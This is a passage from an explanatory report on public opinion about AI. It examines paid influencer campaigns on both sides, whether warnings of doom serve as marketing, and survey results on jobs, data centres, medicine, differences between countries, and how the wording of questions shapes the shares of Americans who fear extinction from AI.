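Most of the posts that the Midas Project found on X had no label. It identified them by their links, which sent readers through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays influencers for clicks and sign-ups. The links are good evidence of who ran the campaigns, but weaker evidence of who ordered them. One post named Build American AI. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* notes that nothing conclusively links Nvidia to the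 posts that favoured it. The Midas Project campaigns for AI safety, so it is not a neutral source.

Election advertisements name the committee behind them, but voters can't tell from a name like "Jobs and Democracy PAC" that it has anything to do with AI. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Public First Action, a different type of organisation, does not have to, and the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that the group had received millions of dollars from unidentified people. Leading the Future's donors are public, but it has sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this breaks the disclosure rules.

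### Is fear a form of marketing?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replies that a warning can be sincere and still help sales. Serazio points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations. To justify them, they need investors to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and warnings that it could end civilisation suggest that it can also do routine office work.

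In an example from Huxiu's essay, Anthropic announced that its newest AI had crossed a dangerous threshold, and on the same page priced it at $125 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of output. But it offered access to only 12 organisations, including Apple and Amazon's cloud business. If Anthropic had wanted only to turn fear into sales, it would presumably have sold to everyone.

Cal Newport, a Georgetown computer scientist who hosts the podcast *Deep Questions*, thinks the marketing explanation is only "partly true". In *Is the AI Doom Fever Breaking?*, a May 2026 episode, he gives a cultural explanation for why executives talked about catastrophe. In the 2000s, a community of engineers around San Francisco began to study unlikely disasters that could kill everyone, including asteroids, pandemics and superintelligence. When ChatGPT arrived, they thought their most exotic worry was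 coming true, and they were thrilled by the idea that they might be the heroes. OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of this community. Newport thinks their leaders kept talking the way their friends did and didn't realise how it sounded to everyone else.

By the spring of 2026, Newport thought AI companies were softening their message. Sam Altman had written that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called predictions of an existential threat ridiculous. Newport gives three reasons. Companies preparing to sell shares were meeting Wall Street bankers who wanted them to stop frightening customers, polls showed the public turning against AI, and journalists had become more sceptical.

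Newport presents this as a theory, and parts of it are shaky. Altman was talking about jobs, not extinction, and Huang had never been a prominent voice of alarm. The softening also did not last across the industry, since Meta's Alexandr Wang warned in November that people could lose control of superintelligence. But Newport's history fits the early record. Elon Musk was warning about AI in 2014, more than a year before he helped found OpenAI, when he had no chatbot to sell. If Newport is right about the bankers, warning of catastrophe was bad marketing by 2026, at least to the public and the stock market, even if it had once impressed venture investors.

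The interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast also count against the marketing theory in its simple form, because industry leaders there were more likely than academics to reach optimistic conclusions. Serazio's version is harder to test because he says the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", so evidence that the speakers are sincere can't refute it. Even if a warning helps sales, it can still be correct.

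### Did donors manufacture the public's fear?

Sacks blames what he calls "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. Some facts support him. Over the past decade, wealthy technology donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants to urge elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Two of the most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic, which critics say would gain from regulation.

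A few sponsors also seem to have wanted to dictate what creators say. Huxiu describes a video that the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder published on 5 September 2026, in which she said she had turned down a high fee from a lobbying firm to tell viewers that AI was about to destroy humanity. The firm would not name its client, and it had a script ready that specified the papers she should cite and the fear she should show. Hossenfelder is the only source for this offer, and the client remains unknown.

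Sacks's claim is much harder to support as an explanation of public opinion. Most of the donors' money went to researchers and policymakers, whom few Americans hear from. At $100,000 a month, the Future of Life Institute's accelerator would spend $1.2 million a year, about a hundredth of what Leading the Future raised. The public also doesn't seem to have absorbed the message the donors care about most. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk below their other worries about AI. Many of the complaints politicians hear are about jobs and data centres, which people would notice without YouTube videos.

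People who accept sponsorship aren't necessarily persuaded by it. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, told the Post that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wanted to show his viewers a variety of opinions. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee behind *AI 2027*, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but saw a risk that many are too friendly with the companies to propose anything that would really hurt them, which is almost the opposite of Sacks's complaint.

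Technology investors have a similar theory about opposition to data centres. A guest on *All-In* suggested that the Chinese Communist Party might be paying for it. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reports that the idea has spread quickly among wealthy Silicon Valley investors despite a lack of evidence. People who expect AI to make the world rich may find it easier to believe that someone is secretly funding the opposition than that neighbours object to noise and higher electricity bills.

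### Does industry money manufacture optimism?

Critics of the industry make the same accusation against it, and they have documents to support it, including scripts and prices. The agencies presumably wanted a mother who talks about AI while she cooks dinner because she seems to be giving her own opinion. Leading the Future replies that it supports a sensible national framework that would create jobs and keep America ahead of China. OpenAI says that it has no corporate connection with either Leading the Future or Build American AI and has given them nothing. That denial doesn't cover its president or the investors with a large stake in it, who provided the money.

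If the spending was meant to make Americans optimistic about AI, it has so far failed. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the super PACs became more careful during 2026 because the public had turned against AI. Bores said the spending against him had drawn attention to the issue. The campaigns may still have had some effect, since opinion might have become even more negative without them.

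Merve Hickok, who leads the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, objects to both camps for a different reason. She thinks their money has polarised policymakers, who now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, while AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

### How to separate paid influence from existing concern

Americans' concern about AI rose sharply in 2023, well before the Future of Life Institute's accelerator or the Frame Fellowship existed, so paid creators can't have started it. Donors may still have had some influence, because nonprofits organised that year's two famous statements on AI risk.

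A stronger test would compare people on either side of the boundary between two television markets, one with the Future of Life Institute's advertisements and one without. Researchers could do this because the institute bought advertising in selected states. Political scientists have studied election advertising this way. If concern rose equally on both sides, the advertisements probably did little. Countries where neither camp spends much offer a rougher comparison, because they differ from America in many other ways.

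Sponsors could also run the test themselves. ControlAI could withhold a sponsored message from a random group of people who would otherwise see it, then ask them and the people who saw it the same questions a month later. Experiments in which people read or watch a warning show whether it can change minds, but this test would show whether it does when people are only half watching a science video. Asking about specific fears would help, because a campaign about extinction should raise worry about extinction more than worry about electricity bills, and Build American AI's second phase should mainly raise worry about China.

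The 30,000 people who used ControlAI's tools would be a good group to survey first. Asking them on the form where they first heard of superintelligence, and whether it worried them before they saw the videos, would help separate the people the videos alarmed from those who were already alarmed and just needed a lawmaker's address.

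## How do people weigh AI's benefits against its dangers?

Most Americans expect AI to help medical research, but in almost every other area that pollsters ask about, more expect harm than benefit. About half are more concerned than excited about AI overall, a share that has hardly changed since 2023. People in India, South Korea and much of Southeast Asia are less worried.

### Concern since 2021

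Pew Research Center has asked American adults six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. It samples from a panel that it recruits at random. The results below come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* and the dates from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The last two columns give the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

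| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Concerned, ages 18–29 | Concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

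Nearly all the increase came between the surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023. Pew used the same wording in both of those surveys, though it had worded the 2021 question slightly differently.

Pew ran its December 2022 survey only two weeks after ChatGPT's release. By the next survey, millions of people had used a chatbot, and the pause letter, Yudkowsky's essay in Time and the one-sentence extinction statement had all made the news. Concern may have risen because people tried the technology, because they heard the warnings, or because newspapers began to cover AI every week. We can't tell which from two surveys. The causes also overlap, since the warnings would have got far less attention if ChatGPT had not made AI familiar. A monthly poll might have separated them, because ChatGPT had been out for almost four months when the pause letter appeared. A jump in concern in January would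 have pointed to the chatbot, and a jump in April or June to the warnings.

Ipsos, a market research company that surveys people in about 30 countries, found a similar jump. The share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review by Stanford University's HAI institute. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) attributes the shift to ChatGPT and notes that opinion has moved little since. But the pause letter also came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so the warnings may also have contributed.

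National concern about AI stayed flat after 2023 because changes in two age groups offset each other. Over three years, concern fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 and rose by 13 points among adults under 30. Young adults were once the least worried age group, but a majority are now more concerned than excited.

Fear of job losses may explain part of this. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose by 12 points, and their general concern about AI rose by 16. Among people aged 30 to 49, the increases were 8 and 4 points. Among those 65 and over, expectations of job losses rose by 5 points and concern stayed the same. Among those aged 50 to 64, expectations of job losses rose by 3 points and concern fell by 9. Concern therefore tended to rise more in age groups where expectations of job losses rose more. But four age groups are too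 few to prove a connection, and general unease about AI could also make people more pessimistic about jobs.

Whether overall opinion of AI worsened in 2026 depends on the survey question. Pew's figure rose by two points, which could be chance. In its 2026 survey with Bentley University, Gallup found that attitudes had cooled, mainly among young adults, after two years of improvement. Quinnipiac University found a larger change. In March, 55% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

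### More use, but little more enthusiasm

Many Americans use AI even though they worry about it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults. In it, 49% used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the question in between. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expected a negative one and 31% expected both equally. People were less pessimistic about AI's effect on their own lives, with 23% expecting it to be positive and 31% negative.

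In the same survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users feel more productive.

People who use AI often are less negative about its effect on the country. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the United States, compared with 29% of those who used it many times or almost every day. The difference remains after the researchers account for age, party, education and income. People who dislike AI may choose not to use it, so the difference doesn't show that using AI makes people more hopeful. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% versus 28%), yet the youngest adults are the most negative about AI's effect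 on society.

### Medicine and science

The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, asked adults about AI's likely effect over the next 10 years in 13 areas. It surveyed about 1,300 adults on seven of the areas in February and March 2026, and about 1,300 on the other six in June and July. The table comes from the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The balance is the share who expected a positive effect minus the share who expected a negative one.

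| Area | Positive | Negative | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% | +41 |
| Government services | 24% | 31% | −7 |
| Education and skills | 29% | 40% | −11 |
| The economy | 19% | 38% | −19 |
| Creative arts | 22% | 43% | −21 |
| Household utility costs | 14% | 38% | −24 |
| Mental health | 17% | 48% | −31 |
| Environment | 15% | 48% | −33 |
| Relations between the US and China | 5% | 43% | −38 |
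| Accuracy of online news and information | 12% | 51% | −39 |
| Jobs | 12% | 58% | −46 |
| Children's safety online | 11% | 61% | −50 |
| Privacy and data security | 6% | 69% | −63 |

Medical research is the only area where hope about AI outweighs concern, and Democrats and Republicans are equally hopeful about it. Podcast guests who promise cures from AI are therefore telling most Americans something they already believe.

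Americans have become less positive about AI in health care. In a January 2026 poll of 1,007 adults by SSRS for the Ohio State University medical centre, 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 81% preferred to have AI and a person read medical scans together.

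These views are compatible because a drug that AI helped to discover still has to pass trials before a doctor prescribes it, whereas a program that misreads a scan could harm the patient directly. Even so, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 34% of Americans had used a chatbot for at least one of eight medical purposes, such as working out a diagnosis or understanding something a doctor had told them.

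CBS News and the polling company YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, the month of the public warnings. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, Americans were optimistic about medical discoveries, but pessimism outweighed optimism overall, and they tended to think AI would cause more problems than it solves.

### Jobs

In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs. In an April Fox News poll, 56% of voters said AI hurt job creation and 21% said it helped (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

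People worry less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of adults feared they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI. That is about four in ten workers, since 30% of the sample didn't work. Worry was highest among people aged 30 to 49, at 44% of everyone in that age group, working or not.

Some of the gap between 71% and 29% comes from differences in the questions, since Pew asked about the next 20 years and the Annenberg question had no time limit. A 60-year-old could reasonably expect AI to eliminate millions of jobs after she retires. But many workers probably also think their own job is harder to automate than other people's, and some of them must be wrong.

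### Energy and the environment

In July 2026, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. About two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned, compared with roughly four in ten Republicans. The Associated Press, the research organisation NORC and the University of Chicago surveyed 3,424 adults, some from a random panel and some volunteers from online panels, and adjusted the results to allow for the difference.

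Only about three in ten were as concerned about air travel or meat production. Emissions can't easily explain this, because livestock farming produces far more greenhouse gas than AI. People may be reacting to how new AI is, or to the data centres that companies want to build near them.

Neither this poll nor Annenberg's included a question about cheap energy from fusion or better solar panels, the benefit that Hassabis and Altman talk about most. The closest evidence is on household utility costs. Only 14% of Americans expected AI to have a good effect on them, 38% expected a bad one, and 26% weren't sure, one of the highest unsure shares for any area.

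People in other countries seem more willing to accept AI's environmental harm. Across 32 countries, an average of 49% told Ipsos that AI's potential benefits outweigh this harm, and 39% disagreed. Disagreement was more common in Western Europe and English-speaking countries.

### Data centres near home

Opposition to data centres has risen faster than any other negative view of AI. In the Annenberg surveys, the share of adults who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while support fell from 21% to 14%. The researchers interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, so the change reflects people changing their minds. Views of AI's effect on the country hardly changed over those months.

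Other pollsters report quite different levels of opposition:

- 71% in a Gallup survey in early March, according to Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026), with 27% in favour. Fewer people opposed a local nuclear power plant.
- 75% in August among 2,045 registered voters whom Embold Research contacted by text message for the energy news company Heatmap, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).
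- 72% in October in a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).
- 46% in a poll by the British research company Public First, which is not the American super PAC network of that name, according to ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). Only 26% were in favour.

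Much of the variation comes from which answers the polls offer. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and 30% did so in the spring. Of those who took a side, 70% were opposed, almost the same as Gallup's 72% that month. By the summer, Annenberg's figure had risen to 81%.

Public First's figure is still low after the same adjustment, at 64%. Public First also asked about nine other kinds of local development, which may have made people judge data centres less harshly, though data centres still came last.

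Embold's figure may be somewhat high, because people who feel strongly are more likely to tap a link in a text message. The trend is more informative than any single figure, since opposition minus support in the Heatmap polls swung by 33 points in a year. Strong support fell from 13% to 4%, according to TechRadar.

Opponents of AI data centres cite environmental and local concerns more often than AI itself. In a New York Times and Siena University poll of 1,503 likely voters in early September, 61% opposed building AI data centres. Asked about their biggest concern, 32% named water or the environment, 21% the effect on local communities and resources, and 18% a general distrust or dislike of AI, according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US*. This fits the Annenberg finding that 60% of heavy AI users oppose a local data centre, nearly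 as many as the 64% of people who never use AI.

### Military use and China

Americans are wary of military AI, though pollsters have asked about it less often. In a poll for The Economist on 6–9 March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that many Americans thought AI companies should be able to limit how the US military uses their tools. This would give private firms a surprising amount of power, given that 59% of adults in Pew's February survey had little or no confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly. Some people may trust the military even less than the companies, or want as many limits as possible.

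A week later, CBS and YouGov surveyed 2,500 adults about which tasks AI should do. According to CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*, people were sceptical of the military using AI to analyse military and intelligence data. Those who wouldn't let AI manage their money or drive their taxi were more likely to oppose it, so part of the objection seems to be a general reluctance to let a machine make important decisions. Both polls were about software that supports the military, so they don't show what Americans think of drones that choose their own targets.

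The Annenberg Public Policy Center's August report labels one survey item "U.S. competition with China", but the spring edition of the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that the question asked about relations between the two countries. The 43% who expected AI to have a negative effect may therefore fear a more hostile relationship rather than an American defeat in the AI race.

### AI experts and the public

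AI experts are far more hopeful than the public. In 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it defined as US residents who had written or presented work for AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. Stanford HAI compares the share of each group that expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years.

| Area | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
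| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% |
| The environment | 36% | 20% |
| Criminal justice | 32% | 19% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The 50-point gap on jobs partly reflects the wording of the question. "How people do their jobs" covers the quality of work as well as the number of workers, so an expert could expect AI to make work more interesting but leave fewer people employed. When Pew asked about the number of jobs, 39% of experts expected fewer and 19% expected more, compared with 64% and 5% of the public. The experts were still more hopeful than the public, but many of them expected job losses.

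Experts know much more than the public about what AI can do, which is a reason to take their hopes seriously. However, people who expect AI to be harmful are less likely to spend a career on it, and researchers benefit when the industry grows. Writing a good paper on machine learning also does not qualify anyone to predict wages or how employers will behave.

Ordinary Americans tend to expect less from AI than experts do, but more harm. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups to predict AI's progress, the public expected slower progress in 71% of the cases where they differed, according to Stanford HAI. The public's pessimism therefore doesn't seem to come from exaggerating AI's abilities. People may doubt that employers and governments will use AI well, an issue on which AI researchers have no special authority.

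### Why are people in parts of Asia less worried?

In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally, according to IT-Online. Concern was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%), according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The mainly excited were not the largest group in any country. Since so few South Koreans are mainly concerned, most are probably ambivalent rather than enthusiastic.

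Ipsos asks a different question, whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In 2025, 59% of people across its 30 countries agreed, up from 55% a year earlier. Asians and Latin Americans were more likely to agree than Europeans and North Americans in both the 2025 and 2026 surveys. Support for building more data centres followed the same pattern in another Public First poll, reported in BizPac Review's *Americans really don't want new AI data centers, poll suggests* (2026). It ranged from 26% in the United States and about 30% in Britain, France and Germany to 65% in India and 74% in Nigeria.

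Ipsos suggests that economic hopes explain much of the difference between countries in excitement about AI. In its *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, excitement tends to be higher in countries with a more hopeful economic outlook. People whose families have grown richer with each new technology have good reason to welcome the next one. But if people in those countries are hopeful about the economy partly because of AI, the explanation is circular.

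Trust in government fits the evidence at least as well. In Stanford HAI's comparison, 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

Changes within the United States also suggest that trust matters. Between 2024 and 2026, as a Republican administration replaced a Democratic one, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. Democrats are now also more negative about AI itself. In October, 63% called it bad for society, compared with 47% of Republicans. Other differences between the parties, such as their views of business and the environment, may contribute to this gap.

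Another possible explanation is that online polls in poorer countries over-represent young, urban and educated people, who may be more enthusiastic about AI. Stanford HAI warns of this in a 47-country survey of AI at work by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, in which more than 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they used AI regularly. The Melbourne researchers report that differences between countries remain after they allow for age and education. Pew also finds little concern in India, where it interviews people face to face, so online sampling can't be the main explanation. But 14% of people in Pew's median country had heard nothing about AI, and they are unlikely to worry about it.

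A fixed cultural liking for technology is the weakest explanation for national attitudes to AI. The share of Indians who said AI made them nervous rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise of any country in the Ipsos survey. From 2022 to 2025, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, while Pew found concern rising in the United States over roughly the same period. National attitudes that can change this much in a few years probably depend on what people expect AI to do to their jobs and incomes.

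### How people can expect benefits and still judge AI harmful

In March 2026, 57% of American voters told NBC News that AI's costs outweighed its benefits, and 34% said the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026). Many of the 57% probably still believe AI has benefits. In a May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS and YouGov, 71% thought AI companies were trying to make medical advances, 78% thought they were trying to replace workers, and 78% thought they wanted power for themselves (CBS News, 2026). At least 49% must therefore have thought the companies were trying both to make medical advances and to replace workers.

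Someone who expects AI to bring both benefits and harms might still conclude that it is bad on balance. For example, a bookkeeper might expect AI to produce a better cancer drug within 15 years and to take her job within three. She may never need the drug, but she needs her wages every month. She may also think that the drug company will keep most of the profit while she and her colleagues lose their income.

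Many Americans also think the harms are more likely than the benefits. In the October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. By comparison, 34% saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier, 20% that it would make people more productive, and 13% that it would create many new jobs. A third saw a high risk of human extinction, though that figure depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

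This comparison is a little unfair to AI. Medicine, the benefit Americans believe in most, isn't among the four benefits that ABC News reports. A "big chance" may also sound more demanding than a "high risk". On a more balanced pair of questions in the same poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, while 50% called it good for themselves and 49% called it bad. Someone who saves an hour a week with a chatbot can see that benefit directly, but learns about AI's effects on elections, children and other people's jobs mostly from the news.

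Annenberg's 13 areas allow a rough check on how people reach an overall view of AI. The average of the 13 balances is −26, close to the spring balance of −25 on AI's effect on the country as a whole (17% positive and 42% negative). The two figures would be expected to match if people gave each area about the same weight, but the match could easily be a coincidence, because a different list of areas would have produced a different average.

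In the same survey, heavy AI users are much more likely than people who never use it to expect benefits in medical research (72% versus 31%) and education (44% versus 14%). But the two groups are about equally likely to expect harm to privacy (69% and 68%) and to be negative about AI's effect on jobs (57% and 58%). Using AI seems to go with expecting more benefits and about the same harms. If so, an AI company with better products may win customers without making them any less worried about their data or their work.

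Americans' priorities for the government lean towards protection. In an autumn 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Most also rated growing the economy and limiting environmental harm that highly. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. People rated each goal separately, so the results don't show how much growth they would give up to protect jobs.

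## How many people think AI could end humanity, and why do polls give different numbers?

Between a quarter and three-quarters of Americans say AI might end humanity, depending on the poll. Most of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions rather than from people changing their minds. In polls from October 2025 to September 2026, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, 53% said it was likely to destroy humanity, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that it would, and 73% were concerned that it could threaten human survival.

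Headlines add to the confusion. In March 2026 the psychology site PsyPost ran *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026), and six months later the technology site Futurism ran *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Together they don't show that fear grew in those six months. The first article described a June 2023 study of 402 people, and the second described a poll about how large the risk is, which people can rate as large without being terrified.

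### The main polls

Politico published its poll on 16 September 2026, days after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. The British pollster Public First asked 2,064 adults online about the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Landymore adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. The other 15% presumably had no opinion.

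Later that month, a Quinnipiac University poll asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The sample size and dates come from *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, a report by the Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News.

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 adults in October 2025, and 53% of them thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll in which the magazine The Argument asked registered voters about extinction in early summer 2026. YouGov has also asked broader questions. In March 2026 it asked about the danger from technology in general, and in an earlier survey (YouGov, 2025) it asked people to choose the most likely causes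 of extinction from a list.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | Question in short | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26%, very small or none 22% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so concerned 14%, not at all 11% |
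| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | Likely 27% |
| YouGov | March 2026 | Adults | How concerned are you that a technology will cause the end of the human race? | Very 14%, somewhat 26%, not very 26%, not at all 19% |
| Yahoo/YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | Very or somewhat likely 53% |
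| YouGov | 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Which of these are most likely to cause human extinction? (Up to three) | Nuclear war 55%, climate change 34%, a pandemic 26%, an asteroid 22%, robots or AI 16% |

### Concern and probability

Quinnipiac measured concern, and people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. A homeowner who thinks there is a 1% chance of a fire may still buy insurance because losing the house would be terrible, but she would tell a pollster that a fire is unlikely. Similarly, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could be among Quinnipiac's 73% but not The Argument's 27%.

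Small differences in wording also matter. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially threaten" human survival. YouGov asked whether people were concerned that a technology "will cause" the end of the human race, and only 41% were. If anything, YouGov's question should have drawn more concern, since "a technology" covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI. But it is much easier to agree that something could be a threat than that it will kill everyone. The September warnings, which came between the two polls, may also explain part of the gap.

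Two questions about likelihood can also give very different results. Yahoo and YouGov found 53% in October 2025, and The Argument found about half that seven months later. One possible reason is that extinction means nobody survives, while AI might "destroy humanity" even if a few million people survived. The Argument also interviewed only registered voters, although that alone is unlikely to halve the figure.

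Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026 doesn't by itself show that fear has grown, because polls in 2023 also found high numbers. In May 2023, 61% of 4,415 adults told Reuters and Ipsos that AI could threaten the future of civilisation, according to Reason's *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* (2023). In July, YouGov polled 1,001 people, and three in four Democrats and three in four Republicans said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Both 2023 questions used the word "could".

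### How 17% becomes 63%

The Politico poll can support different headlines depending on how its answers are grouped. In the poll, 17% of people call the destruction of humanity by AI almost certain. Adding those who see a significant risk brings the share to 37%, and adding those who see a moderate risk brings it to 63%. But 48% think the risk is moderate at most, since 26% said moderate and 22% said very small or none. An editor who wanted to calm readers could accurately report only the 48% figure.

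Politico chose the largest total, writing that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. That wording is loose. The number who think it possible may be higher than 63%, since some people who see a very small risk also think that AI could destroy humanity, but the number who expect it or worry about it a lot is probably much lower.

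The total depends heavily on people who chose "moderate", the most common answer. People who haven't thought much about a question tend to choose something near the middle of the scale because it commits them to the least. They also mean different things by "moderate". One person might call a 5% chance of extinction moderate because the stakes are so high, while another might use the word only for something close to even odds, so these answers can't be converted into a p(doom) for the public.

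In The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% of both Trump and Harris voters called the destruction of humanity almost certain, and nearly equal shares (27% and 29%) called the risk moderate. The two groups differed mostly on the "significant" answer, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters gave.

Grouping poll answers differently can also create a false trend. SmarterArticles, a British blog, compares the 53% from October 2025 with Politico's 63% and concludes that belief in extinction "rose on cue" after the September warnings. But the 63% includes people who saw a moderate risk, and they may not think extinction is even somewhat likely. If only the 37% who saw a significant risk or worse are counted, belief fell by 16 points. Neither change is good evidence that opinion shifted, because the two polls had different questions and answer options. The October poll by ABC News and the Washington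 Post, in which a third of Americans saw a high risk of extinction, is much closer to the 37%.

### When people just say yes

Some people tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection, or because it seems polite. Survey researchers call this agreement bias. It is strongest in yes-or-no questions and in questions that present only one side.

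In September 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% said yes, 17% no and 20% were unsure. The question includes frightening examples and no opposing argument, so it's surprising that more than a third didn't say yes. The 63% happens to match Politico's total, but this question is about misuse and doesn't mention extinction.

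In the Yahoo and YouGov survey, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. But 61% also thought it likely that AI would keep improving without ever surpassing people. So at least 24% called both of the last two outcomes likely, though they are hard to reconcile. Some of them may have meant that each was fairly plausible, since "somewhat likely" is vague. Others probably just agreed with each item as it came up.

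A condition in the question can have a similar effect. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Someone who trusts companies to install safeguards could agree with that without fearing AI.

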